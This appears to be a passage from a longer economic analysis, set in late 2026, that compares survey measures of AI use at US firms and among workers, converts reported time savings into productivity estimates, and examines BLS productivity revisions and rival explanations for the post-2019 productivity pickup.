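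The wording changed again on October 19, 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The Bureau now asks whether a business uses "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that the share of firms answering yes then fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. The Bureau includes "do not know" answers in the total when it calculates the yes share. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the yes share rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. Nobody has established that the new name caused the increase in "do not know" answers, but the small fall in the headline rate that autumn is not evidence that use fell. Goldman Sachs's December 1 tracker put the Census rate at 25%, according to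 IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026).

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey workers instead of firms. Since August 2024, they have asked 5,000 to 6,000 people each quarter whether they use generative AI for their job, through a module in the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of adults aged 18 to 64. In November 2025, 40.7% of workers did, 35.2% had used it in the past week, and 12% had used it daily. By the second quarter of 2026, nearly four in ten had used it in the past week, according to a tracker kept by the writer Dror Poleg.

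Jonathan Hartley of Stanford and colleagues also survey workers, at irregular intervals. The first wave had over 4,200 respondents, but the blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025) points out that the researchers did not report the size of later waves. The share of workers using AI at work was 30.1% in December 2024 and 43.2% the following spring. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, July 2026 version) puts the share in the mid to high 30s at the end of 2025.

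Gallup has the largest sample of workers, more than 23,000 per quarter. It recruits its panel by random sampling, which should make it more representative than an open online survey. Its headline number counts anyone who uses AI at work at least a few times a year, so it includes people who rarely use it. The table combines three articles by Gallup's Andy Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises* (2025), *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026) and *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026), with the latest figures from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

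| Share of US employees using AI at work | A few times a year or more | A few times a week or more | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| August 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| February 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |
| August 2026 | 53% | 32% | 16% |

Daily use doubled in a little over a year while total use grew by a third, so growth has moved from people trying AI to people relying on it. Daily use is still low outside the technology industry, where 44% of employees use AI daily. In seven of the ten industries Gallup tracks, the share is between 8% and 17%. Daily use is probably lower still in most other countries. *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (Nairametrics, 2026) reported that an OECD survey of nearly 70,000 adults in 62 countries found fewer than 10% using generative AI for work daily.

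### From 10% to 45%

For roughly the same months, the estimates form a kind of ladder.

| What the figure counts | Estimate | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI to produce goods or services (Census, old wording) | about 10% | Early October 2025 |
| Firms using AI in any function (Census, new wording) | 17% | November 2025 |
| Share of employment at those firms (Census) | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
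| Workers using generative AI for their job (Bick and colleagues) | 41% | November 2025 |
| Workers using any AI a few times a year or more (Gallup) | 45% | August 2025 |

The difference between 17% and 32% comes only from weighting. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers, while the 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employ 56%. Large firms also use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the Census files that 40.7% of the largest firms used AI in the autumn of 2026, against about 23% of those with fewer than 50 employees. On those numbers, the national rate is about 23% if every firm counts equally and about 34% if every employee does. Weighting by employee is better for estimating the effect on national output, since a bank with 50,000 staff matters more than a barber shop. The 32%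 in the table comes from Bonney and colleagues' *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026).

Many people at firms that use AI don't use it themselves. In November 2025, the Atlanta Fed asked about 1,000 executives whether their firms used any of seven AI technologies, including robotics and machine learning. It estimated that 78% of the labor force worked at firms that did. Allen treats this as an upper bound on the share of workers with access to AI tools. Ramp's adoption rate for September 2025, 43.8%, weights each firm equally, as the Census rate does, but comes from a less typical sample.

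Question wording also matters, though how much is in dispute. European Union officials show firms a list of eight AI technologies and ask whether they use any of them for any purpose. Among European firms that use AI, only 21% use it in production, compared with 35% in marketing and sales. On average, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is five times the share using it in production. Bick et al. applied that ratio to the 7% of US firms that reported using AI in production in early 2025 and predicted that 34% used it for some purpose. They conclude that the gap between the 35% to 40% of workers who used AI and the 5% to 7% of firms that did was mostly an illusion.

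The prediction was far from the result of the Census Bureau's new question. By October, 10% of firms were using AI in production, so the European ratio implies that 45% were using it for some purpose, but the Bureau found 17%. The authors acknowledge the gap and suggest that the European list prompts firms to remember tools that a general question misses. That is plausible, but it means either that the American figure is still far too low or that Europe's ratio does not apply to America.

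The surveys agree much more closely on daily use than on any use. Daily use at work was 12% in Bick and colleagues' survey in November 2025 and 10% in Gallup's in August. Hartley and colleagues found that about a third of AI users used it daily, which also gives about 12% when applied to an adoption rate in the mid to high 30s. People apparently differ much more in whether they count occasional use as using AI than in whether they count daily use.

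### The autumn 2025 plateau

In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Census data showing that AI use at firms with 250 or more employees fell from about 14% in July to about 12% in late August. The story spread, although ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* noted as a problem that the survey question covered only production.

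The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom*, published that November, gave fuller evidence that AI use was stalling. By its estimate, the employment-weighted Census rate had fallen by a percentage point to 11%. Hartley's figure had dropped from 46% in June to 37% in September. Daily use in Bick's survey had risen only from 12.1% to 12.6% in a year, and Ramp's adoption rate had levelled off. The article's suggested explanations included economic uncertainty, middle managers quietly winding down AI projects, and disappointment with the results. It also noted that the spread of home computers slowed in the late 1980s before taking off in the 1990s.

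By contrast, other figures from the same months showed growth. Gallup's total rose five points between the second and third quarters. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported that 54.6% of adults used generative AI at work or at home, up ten points in a year. The same survey's November round showed the strongest quarterly growth in work use since the survey began.

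In 2026 nearly every series rose. The Census rate for all firms went from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a page by the consultant Kent Applied. Among the largest firms, where use had supposedly fallen, the rate went from about 30% in February to about 40% in October. The rise was uneven at first. Between December and May, use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Gallup's total rose eight points in the year to August. In August the St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog described weekly use, hours assisted by AI and time saved as all trending steadily upward. Only Hartley's series showed no rebound, and its rate at the end of 2025 was still near its September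 level.

Sampling error explains some of the plateau. Only about 2% of Census responses, or roughly 440 firms per round, came from firms with 250 or more employees, so a rate of 13% can easily be off by three points either way. Averaging six rounds, as Willison does, reduces the error to a little over one point, which makes a two-point fall somewhat large to be pure chance. But the Census Bureau also replaced its whole sample on July 14, 2025, at about the time the decline began, so the peak came mostly from one set of firms and the lower figures increasingly from another. Estimates for single industries are also noisy, with standard errors of 1 to 3 points according to the think tank EIG.

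Daily AI use in Bick's survey rose only from 12.1% in August 2024 to 12.6% in August 2025. With about 5,500 respondents each time, that result is compatible with anything from a small fall to a gain of nearly two percentage points. The growth rate also depends on the starting month. Allen's figures for the same survey imply that daily use grew by a third between November 2024 and November 2025, from 9.1% to 12%. Unless the two calculations use different groups of people, daily use fell three points in the autumn of 2024 and then recovered.

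Hartley's nine-point drop is too large to be chance, since the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points even with only 1,000 respondents per wave. More likely, the mix of people who answered changed between waves. The alternative is that many people stopped using AI at work that summer, which Gallup's much larger sample contradicts, though some occasional users may well have stopped.

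Gallup's total for AI use rose only one point in the last quarter of 2025, from 45% to 46%. An analyst could have mistaken this for a turning point, but by February growth had picked up again, and the total rose four points in the next quarter. Anyone who joined the two Census series in November 2025 would have made the opposite mistake, because AI adoption would have appeared to nearly double in six weeks.

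### From time saved to growth

Economists turn reported time savings into an estimate of growth with a short formula:

TFP gain ≈ share of work affected × saving on that work × labor's share of costs

The calculation multiplies labor savings by labor's share of costs because labor is only part of firms' costs. If wages are 60% of costs, a 10% saving of labor cuts total costs by 6%. The result is how much AI has raised the level of TFP, and this gain adds to growth only while it is rising. If firms then add equipment to match the freed labor, output per hour can rise by more than TFP.

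For the data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) asked people who had used generative AI for their job in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported that users in an earlier round saved 5.4% of their hours, a little over two hours in a 40-hour week, and estimated a 1.1% gain in productivity for the whole workforce.

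About three in ten employed adults used AI for work in a given week in late 2024, and nearly four in ten did in mid-2026. The table uses 39% for the later date, sets labor's share at 60%, and assumes that users work average hours. The last row also assumes that users came to save 8% of their hours, to show how much the results depend on that figure.

| | Workers using AI weekly | Hours each user saves | Hours saved, all workers | TFP gain |
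|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 30% | 5.4% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Mid-2026, same saving per user | 39% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Mid-2026, larger saving per user | 39% | 8% | 3.1% | 1.9% |

Most of the 1.3% gain had already happened by late 2024. Over the next year and a half it grew by only 0.3 points, which adds about 0.2 points a year to productivity growth. With the larger saving, it adds about 0.6 points a year. The OECD estimates that current AI use could add 0.2 to 0.6 points a year to TFP growth, which happens to be the same range.

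Forecasts that use the same formula can differ by a factor of ten. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs used in two 2024 papers, one by Daron Acemoglu and the other by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Both papers split the share of work affected into the tasks AI could do and the fraction of those worth automating.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
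|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could do, as a share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Fraction of those that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average saving on those tasks | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| Per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points | about 10 |

Most of the gap comes from the share of the economy's work that AI affects within ten years, which Acemoglu puts at 4.6% and Aghion and Bunel at 30%. The rest comes mainly from the saving on each task. Acemoglu's GDP forecast, given earlier, is higher than 0.07 points a year because it also includes investment. Anton Korinek, Chad Jones and three co-authors ran a similar calculation in 2026 for the six years to 2030. Their modest, substantial and extreme scenarios come to 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 points a year. In the extreme scenario, AI affects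 30% of all work by 2030 and cuts the cost of that work by more than half.

The survey answers should help in choosing between these forecasts. The product of Acemoglu's first three inputs is a saving of about 1.2% of labor costs over a decade. Workers reported saving about 1.6% of all hours by late 2024, which, if accurate, means that the savings had exceeded Acemoglu's ten-year forecast after two years of chatbots. Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply 12%, so the 2.1% of mid-2026 would be about a sixth of that. The choice between the forecasts therefore depends heavily on whether each hour that workers report saving produces an hour's worth of extra output.

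### Why saved time may not become output

Survey respondents never observe how long their work would have taken without AI, so they have to estimate it, and they may overestimate. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If typical workers use it about as much, they would have to do 3.7 hours of work in those 1.5 hours to save 5.4% of a 40-hour week, which is about two and a half times their normal speed. At Acemoglu's 27% saving, they would save about half an hour. Executives are not typical workers, so this is only a rough check, but the reported savings look high.

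The question also counts time saved on work that would not have been worth doing without AI. Suppose an analyst uses AI to write a report in half an hour that would have taken four hours by hand. The analyst would report saving three and a half hours. But if the report was not worth four hours of work, nobody would have written it without AI, and the economy has gained less than three and a half hours of useful work.

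Real time savings can also fail to raise a firm's output, and longer breaks are only one reason. The Economist cites a paper by Yvonne Chen and colleagues on a "mediocrity trap", in which AI makes it easy to produce good-enough work and better workers put in less effort. The Baumol effect also applies within a single business. The OECD notes that speeding up some tasks does not automatically raise a firm's output when other activities limit it. AI use is also narrow. In Bonney and colleagues' data, 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer functions.

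Gallup found a similar pattern in May 2026. In organizations that have adopted AI, 65% of employees said it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

Executives report smaller effects. In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their own firms over the previous three years, though they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026) ("The paradox of 2026"), in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, reports the findings of an October 2026 revision covering almost 9,000 executives in seven countries. By then 78% of firms used AI, and executives estimated that it added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth. This is about what the formula gives for the most recent period, but executives are guessing too, and a manager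 may not notice a 1% change in output per hour.

The best evidence on what happens to the saved time comes from Denmark, where researchers can match survey answers to government records. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compared workers and workplaces that had taken up chatbots with others, before and after adoption. Most employers in the exposed occupations had chatbot initiatives, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. Yet the study found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out large effects. Workers may still have produced more, with their employers keeping the gain, but checking this requires output data.

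## Official productivity figures and their revisions

If employers are keeping the gains from AI, those gains should appear in output per hour, which counts what firms produce no matter who gets the money. The official US series, published quarterly by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, combines estimates that different agencies revise on different schedules. A revision that barely changes the level of output can turn a quarter of strong productivity growth into a weak one.

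### How BLS calculates output per hour

BLS does not collect productivity data. It calculates productivity from estimates of the dollar value of output, the rise in prices and the hours people worked:

output per hour = dollar output ÷ prices ÷ hours worked

The dollar values and most of the prices come from BEA's GDP accounts. According to the November figures, nonfarm businesses' dollar output grew about 9.6% in the second quarter of 2026, their prices rose 7.0% and hours rose 0.3%, all at annualized rates. Productivity therefore grew 2.1% (1.096 ÷ 1.070 ÷ 1.003 = 1.021).

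Measured productivity growth depends heavily on measured prices. In the third quarter, growth in dollar output slowed to about 5.8%, yet productivity growth rose to 3.6% because measured price growth fell from 7.0% to 2.0%. If true price growth had been 6.0% in the second quarter and 3.0% in the third, with one point of inflation recorded in the wrong quarter, productivity growth would have slowed from 3.1% to 2.6% instead of accelerating.

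Data on hours come mainly from a monthly survey of employers, which counts jobs and paid hours. BLS subtracts paid leave, adds off-the-clock work using a household survey, and uses the same survey for farm workers, the self-employed and unpaid family workers. This method probably misses some of the time AI saves. If AI lets a salaried employee finish the week's work by Friday noon and the employee unofficially takes the afternoon off, the employer still pays for the full week. The free afternoon would count as work, and measured output per hour would not change.

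Growth is the change between two levels, so an error in the latest level affects short periods most:

error in annualized growth ≈ 4 × error in level ÷ number of quarters

If the latest level of output per hour is 0.4% too high, annualized growth looks 1.6 points too high over one quarter, 0.4 points over one year, and 0.2 points over two years. If the next quarter's level is then measured correctly, annualized growth in that quarter looks 1.6 points too low.

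Each quarter's figure goes through several rounds of revision:

| When | What changes |
|---|---|
| About 5 weeks after the quarter ends | First estimate, from the first GDP figure |
| About 9 or 10 weeks | BEA's second GDP estimate, and later data on hours |
| About 18 weeks, with the next quarter's first estimate | BEA's later GDP estimate |
| Once a year, in the release for the fourth quarter | Corrected payroll counts, which change hours for at least five years back |
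| Once a year, in the release for the third quarter | BEA's annual update, which in 2026 changed output back to 2021 |

### Growth since 2019

In its November 5, 2026 release, BLS estimated that output per hour had grown 2.2% a year since the last quarter of 2019, with output growing 2.7% a year and hours 0.4%. This productivity growth is faster than the 1.5% a year of the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947.

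Productivity growth has been very uneven. Output per hour rose 2.1% in 2021, fell 1.5% in 2022, and rose 2.0% in 2023, 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. Growth was fastest in 2024, when fewer people used AI at work than in 2025.

The quarterly figures make the recent past look quite different from the yearly ones.

| Quarter | Change from the previous quarter, annualized | Change from a year earlier |
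|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | −0.1% | 2.3% |
| 2025, second | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| 2025, third | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| 2025, fourth | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 2026, first | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| 2026, second | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| 2026, third | 3.6% | 2.1% |

Between the first and third quarters of 2026, the quarterly rate of productivity growth rose from 1.4% to 3.6%, while growth over the year fell from 2.8% to 2.1%. Both are correct, because the yearly figure for the first quarter still included the two strong quarters of mid-2025, which had dropped out by the third quarter. In November, people could therefore cite official figures as evidence for or against a boom.

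Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity* warns that the quarterly figures swing widely and should be interpreted cautiously. It also looks at growth over eight quarters, which it describes as generally firm since late 2022. This growth was about 2.4% a year over the period ending in the third quarter of 2026.

### The fourth quarter of 2025 in four versions

The table shows how the estimates for four quarters changed from release to release.

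| Release | 2025, third quarter | 2025, fourth quarter | 2026, first quarter | 2026, second quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 8, 2026 | 4.9% | | | |
| March 5 | 5.2% | 2.8% | | |
| March 24 | 5.2% | 1.8% | | |
| May 7 | 5.2% | 1.6% | 0.8% | |
| June 4 | 5.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% | |
| August 6 | 5.2% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| November 5 | 4.5% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 2.1% |

Economists had expected productivity to grow 1.9% in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Reuters' *US productivity slows in fourth quarter* (2026). The first estimate was 2.8%, but it was cut to 1.8% 19 days later, after BEA halved its estimate of GDP growth in the quarter from 1.4% to 0.7%, as JM Financial Services' *US labor productivity growth revised lower, labor costs rise in fourth quarter* (2026) explained. The next GDP estimate lowered the productivity growth figure to 1.6%, and BEA's annual update lowered it to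 1.2%.

The revision to productivity growth came almost entirely from output. Between March and November, BLS lowered its estimate of output growth from 2.6% to 1.0% and left its estimate of the change in hours at −0.2%. This revision of 1.6 points at an annual rate amounts to about 0.4% of one quarter's output.

By May the figure had fallen 1.2 points, a somewhat unusual cut, just outside the range that covers about 80% of revisions at that stage. The early figures for 2026 were also wrong, but they were mostly too low. The estimate of first-quarter growth went from 0.8% to 0.3%, back to 0.8% and then to 1.4%, again because the output figures changed and the hours figures did not. Haver Analytics' *Revised Productivity in Q2* (2026) reported in early September that the second-quarter figure had held at 1.4%, but two months later it was 2.1%.

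Revisions to individual quarters largely cancel out in the average. Productivity growth over the four quarters averaged 2.5% as first published and 2.3% on the November figures, a change of less than 0.2 points before rounding, although single quarters moved by as much as 1.6 points. The revisions also changed the timing of the slump. The early figures showed healthy growth at the end of 2025 and a slump in early 2026, while the November figures show the slump at the end of 2025 and growth rising in every quarter since.

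On December 8, BLS is scheduled to revise its estimate of productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026, probably upward from 3.6%. On November 25, BEA raised its estimate of GDP growth in the quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, mainly because of stronger investment and consumer spending, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026). If the whole increase was in nonfarm businesses, which produce about 76% of GDP, their output growth would rise by about 1.2 percentage points and their productivity growth would be about 4.8%. Productivity growth over the year would rise only to about 2.4%.

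Nearly half of that 0.9-point upward revision to GDP growth came from prices. Dow Jones Newswires' *US-Wirtschaft überrascht* (2026) ("US economy surprises") reported that the estimate of overall price growth had dropped from 2.3% to 1.9%. Hours may also be revised slightly. The monthly jobs report cut the September job gain from 60,000 to 3,000, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* (2026). With roughly 160 million payroll jobs, that cut would add less than a tenth of a point to the quarter's productivity growth.

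### Brynjolfsson's 2.7%

The most prominent claim that the official data had begun to show an AI boom came in February 2026, when the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, published "The AI productivity take-off is finally visible" in the Financial Times. He was replying to a familiar complaint, which Marginal Revolution used as the title of its post on the article, *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026).

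Brynjolfsson's argument started from the annual correction to the payroll figures. Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that the correction cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. GDP had apparently kept growing well, and forecasts based on partial data put fourth-quarter growth at 3.7%. If fewer people had produced the same output, output per hour must have been higher. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade.

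The article also placed this result on the J-curve, a pattern Furman expects too. According to The Decoder's summary, Brynjolfsson attributes the initial dip to firms having to reorganize work and train people first. The 2025 data suggested to him that the United States was moving from this investment phase to a "harvest phase," in which the earlier effort becomes measurable output.

Brynjolfsson cautioned that confirming a lasting trend would take several more periods of sustained growth, and that geopolitical or monetary shocks could cancel the gains. He also said that many businesses still used AI in minimal ways and that only a small group of power users saw dramatic time savings.

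Torsten Slok, the chief economist of Apollo, disagreed that same weekend, writing that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". Slok found no sign of it in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins and earnings forecasts of large American companies outside the seven biggest technology stocks. Slok left open whether a J-curve was delaying the effect.

Brynjolfsson was right that the payroll correction would raise productivity. In March, BLS lowered hours in every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised productivity growth in 2024 by 0.2 points to 3.0%. But the missing 403,000 jobs are about a quarter of one percent of all payroll jobs, so they could add at most about a quarter of a point to growth in 2025. The supposed doubling, from 1.4% to 2.7%, is a gain of 1.3 points, so nearly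 all of it had to come from output or from the choice of baseline.

Brynjolfsson's article put fourth-quarter GDP growth at 3.7%. No official estimate existed when he wrote it because a government shutdown had delayed the data. BEA first estimated growth at 1.4%, then revised it to 0.7% a few weeks later.

How much this matters depends on how one measures a year's growth. One way is to compare the average level of 2025 with the average level of 2024. Growth of 3.7% where the real figure was 0.7% makes fourth-quarter GDP about 0.7% too high, but the average for the year less than 0.2% too high. The other way is to compare the last quarter of 2025 with the last quarter of 2024, and then the whole 0.7% counts. The official results on both measures are these:

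| Release | 2025 average over 2024 average | Fourth quarter over fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| March 5, 2026 | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| March 24 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| August 6 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| November 5 | 2.3% | 2.4% |

For 19 days in March, one official figure slightly exceeded Brynjolfsson's estimate of 2.7%. The November update later moved the average for the year slightly back toward that estimate by shifting growth from the second half of 2025 into late 2024 and early 2025. The estimate is now 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points too high, a fairly small error given that it was made before the official data came out.

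The claim that 2025 began a "harvest" of productivity gains from AI has held up less well. It implies that productivity should have grown faster in 2025 than in 2024, but growth was nearly a percentage point slower. Growth has averaged 2.4% over the first three quarters of 2026, about the same as in 2025. Brynjolfsson's own test was several more periods of sustained gains, and this steady growth does not yet meet it clearly enough to distinguish a harvest from an ordinary period of good growth.

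BLS also publishes a separate productivity series for nonfinancial corporations, which covers about half of GDP and uses data on companies' costs and incomes. In August this series showed productivity growth of 2.9% in 2025, against 2.1% in the main series for all nonfarm businesses. The gap could have served as evidence that the main series was missing a boom. In November BLS revised the corporate figure down to 2.1% and the main one up to 2.3%, so the apparent boom in the corporate sector had been a measurement error.

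### Choosing a window and a baseline

The growth rate to the third quarter of 2026 depends on when the count begins. All the rates below use the November figures.

| Starting quarter | Annualized growth to the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2026, second | 3.6% |
| 2025, third | 2.1% |
| 2025, first | 2.8% |
| 2024, third | 2.4% |
| 2024, first | 2.6% |
| 2019, fourth | 2.2% |

Longer windows reduce the effect of measurement errors, but they do not correct for an abnormal starting point, such as the pandemic years. The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds* calculated productivity growth from several starting points using the figures BLS published in January 2026. Growth was 2.0% a year since the end of 2019 but 1.3% a year since the start of 2021, which is slower than in the 2010s. These rates imply that output per hour grew about 4.5% a year in the five quarters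 between those two dates. Much of that growth was probably due to lockdowns, which raised the average by putting many people out of work in restaurants, hotels and other services with low output per hour.

The same problem affects any comparison of growth before and after AI arrived. Dividing the years from 2017 to 2025 at two neighboring points gives opposite results. (The calculation takes the 2022 figure from the March release and the rest from November.)

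| Dividing year | Yearly growth from 2017 to that year | Yearly growth from that year to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| 2022 | 1.9% | 2.5% |

The lower row starts at the end of 2022, when chatbots came into wide use, and shows an acceleration of 0.6 points. But productivity fell in 2022, so some of the growth since then is recovery. The upper row understates underlying growth because it starts from a level that the lockdowns had pushed up.

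Brynjolfsson's 1.4% baseline has a related weakness. It is close to the average for 2007–19 but too low for the ten years before 2025. On the BLS index, output per hour rose 15.8% between 2017 and 2024, or 2.1% a year. The decade to 2024 could have averaged 1.4% only if productivity had not grown between 2014 and 2017. Growth of 2.7% is only 0.6 points above a 2.1% baseline, and the official 2.3% is only 0.2 points above it.

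The average for the whole business cycle is the safest of the usual choices. It starts before the pandemic, so the jump in 2020 and the fall in 2022 largely offset each other, and it covers 27 quarters, so measurement errors in the latest one barely affect it. However, it includes three years before chatbots were in wide use, and it will respond very slowly if growth does change. If productivity growth rose to 3.2% tomorrow and stayed there, the average since 2019 would rise from 2.2% to only about 2.3% after a full year.

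The same long average will settle Brynjolfsson's bet that productivity growth will average 1.8% in the 2020s, which geekway describes in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. If the bet covers the ten years from the end of 2019, output per hour now needs to grow only about 1.0% a year until the end of 2029 for Brynjolfsson to win. That is slower than in the 2010s, so Brynjolfsson could win even if AI never speeds up growth.

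## Whether AI caused the productivity pickup

Output per hour has grown faster in recent years than in the 2010s, and any explanation has to account for a pickup of roughly 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points a year. The lower figure is the difference between the BLS averages for 2007–19 and for the years since 2019. The higher one comes from CSIS, a Washington think tank, which puts growth at 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and 2.4% since 2022.

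The non-AI explanations for the pickup overlap considerably. For example, when a farm loses workers to tighter immigration rules, it has more machinery per remaining worker, so economists can count the same event as a change in the workforce or as capital deepening. The separate estimates can therefore add up to more than 100% of the pickup without any contribution from AI.

### Slower growth in hours

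Productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours. CSIS calculates that labor input grew about 1.3 points a year more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–19, while output growth barely changed. That slowdown is large enough to account for the whole measured rise in TFP growth, leaving a slightly negative remainder to attribute to technology.

This arithmetic does not show the cause, because the figures would look the same if AI had let firms produce as much with fewer people. CSIS attributes the pickup to labor hoarding. In 2020 and 2021 many firms kept more workers than they needed because they expected demand to rebound. The rebound was slow, and from 2022 the firms reduced the surplus, which raised output per hour without any new technology.

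To test this, CSIS compared industries. Growth in hours slowed most after 2022 in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers through 2021. CSIS also tried six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and none of them predicted where growth in hours slowed or where productivity sped up. This is good evidence about where growth in hours fell but weaker evidence about productivity, because the reported link is between hoarding and hours, and the industry data end in 2024, when AI use was still light.

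The end of labor hoarding can raise productivity only by as much as hoarding lowered it. Output per hour fell 1.5% in 2022, leaving it about 3% below its old trend of 1.5% growth a year. From 2022 to 2025 it grew about 3% more in total than that trend. If hoarding caused the whole 2022 shortfall, its end could explain the whole pickup since then. But lockdowns had raised the 2021 level by putting many people in low-output services out of work, and their return caused part of the 2022 fall. If hoarding caused only half the shortfall, its end added about half a point a year to growth over the three years. Firms can let surplus workers go only once, so if productivity keeps growing at 2.4% a year through 2027 and 2028, this explanation will be much less plausible.

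CSIS also compares the pickup with earlier ones. From 1995 to 2000, output grew about 5% a year, compared with a norm of 3%, and productivity rose alongside it. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, output grew more slowly, and productivity rose because firms had cut hours faster than output. CSIS argues that today's growth looks like that of 2009. It rejects a comparison with the early personal computer years, 1987 to 1995, because hours were rising then and are falling now.

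BLS's figures, though, show that hours have grown 0.4% a year since the end of 2019. The comparison also makes too little allowance for a shortage of workers. Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) noted in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* that job creation and labor force growth had both been near zero over the previous year. If hours do not grow, productivity growth of 2.5% gives output growth of 2.5%, which is below the old norm even in a technology boom. Output growth of 5% a year would then require productivity growth of 5%, much faster than in the 1990s. CSIS's comparison does show that AI has not set off a broad boom in sales and hiring like the one of that decade.

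Tighter immigration policy is another reason for slow growth in hours. The Economist article in The Nightly argues that it raised average productivity by changing who works, and that a sharp decline in temporary employment had a similar effect. The article does not estimate the size of the immigration effect, but a rough calculation suggests it is small. If a million people, about 0.6% of payroll employment, left jobs that produce half the national average per hour, average output per hour would rise by about 0.3%, once. To add a full point to growth every year, about three million such workers would have to leave every year. Productivity also grew fastest in 2024, before most of the tightening. Immigration policy probably helped a little in 2025 and 2026, but it cannot explain the pickup before that.

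### Older technology, busier capacity and more capital

The pandemic itself may have raised productivity. Advisorpedia's *Productivity Rebound Accelerates as AI Impact Still Lies Ahead* suggests that it hit less productive firms hardest, made businesses adopt digital processes quickly, and moved many people into jobs that suited them better. These effects are plausible but very hard to measure. They would mostly have raised the level of productivity by 2022. Even after falling that year, output per hour was about 2% higher than if it had grown 1.5% a year from 2017, which leaves room for such effects. They could also explain the fast growth of 2023 to 2025 only if they kept growing after the pandemic, for instance because firms took years to learn to use software they had bought in a hurry.

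It is easier to check whether firms are working their existing people and machines harder, because the San Francisco Fed publishes a TFP series that tries to remove this effect. Klein, who writes the newsletter The Overshoot, explains that the bank's economists subtract the effects of hours worked, the capital stock, labor quality and the business cycle from output growth. They cannot observe how hard a factory is running, so they infer it mainly from hours per worker, on the theory that a busy firm asks for overtime before it hires.

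CSIS reports that utilization-adjusted TFP grew 0.07% over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026, while labor productivity grew about 2.5%. On these figures, nearly all of the labor productivity growth came from sources other than better technology. If capital deepening contributed 0.9 points and labor composition 0.4, as in BLS's figures for 2025, then heavier use of existing capacity supplied the remaining point or so. This would fit Tedeschi's suspicion about longer factory hours and fuller hotels.

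The 0.07% deserves little weight because it is what remains after subtracting several estimates from another over a single year, and an error in any of them changes the result. The longer record is more informative. The San Francisco Fed shows that labor productivity and utilization-adjusted TFP moved together for a while after the pandemic, and then labor productivity began to grow faster. Its economists interpret the gap as capital deepening and note that a similar one opened around mid-1996, early in the last technology boom.

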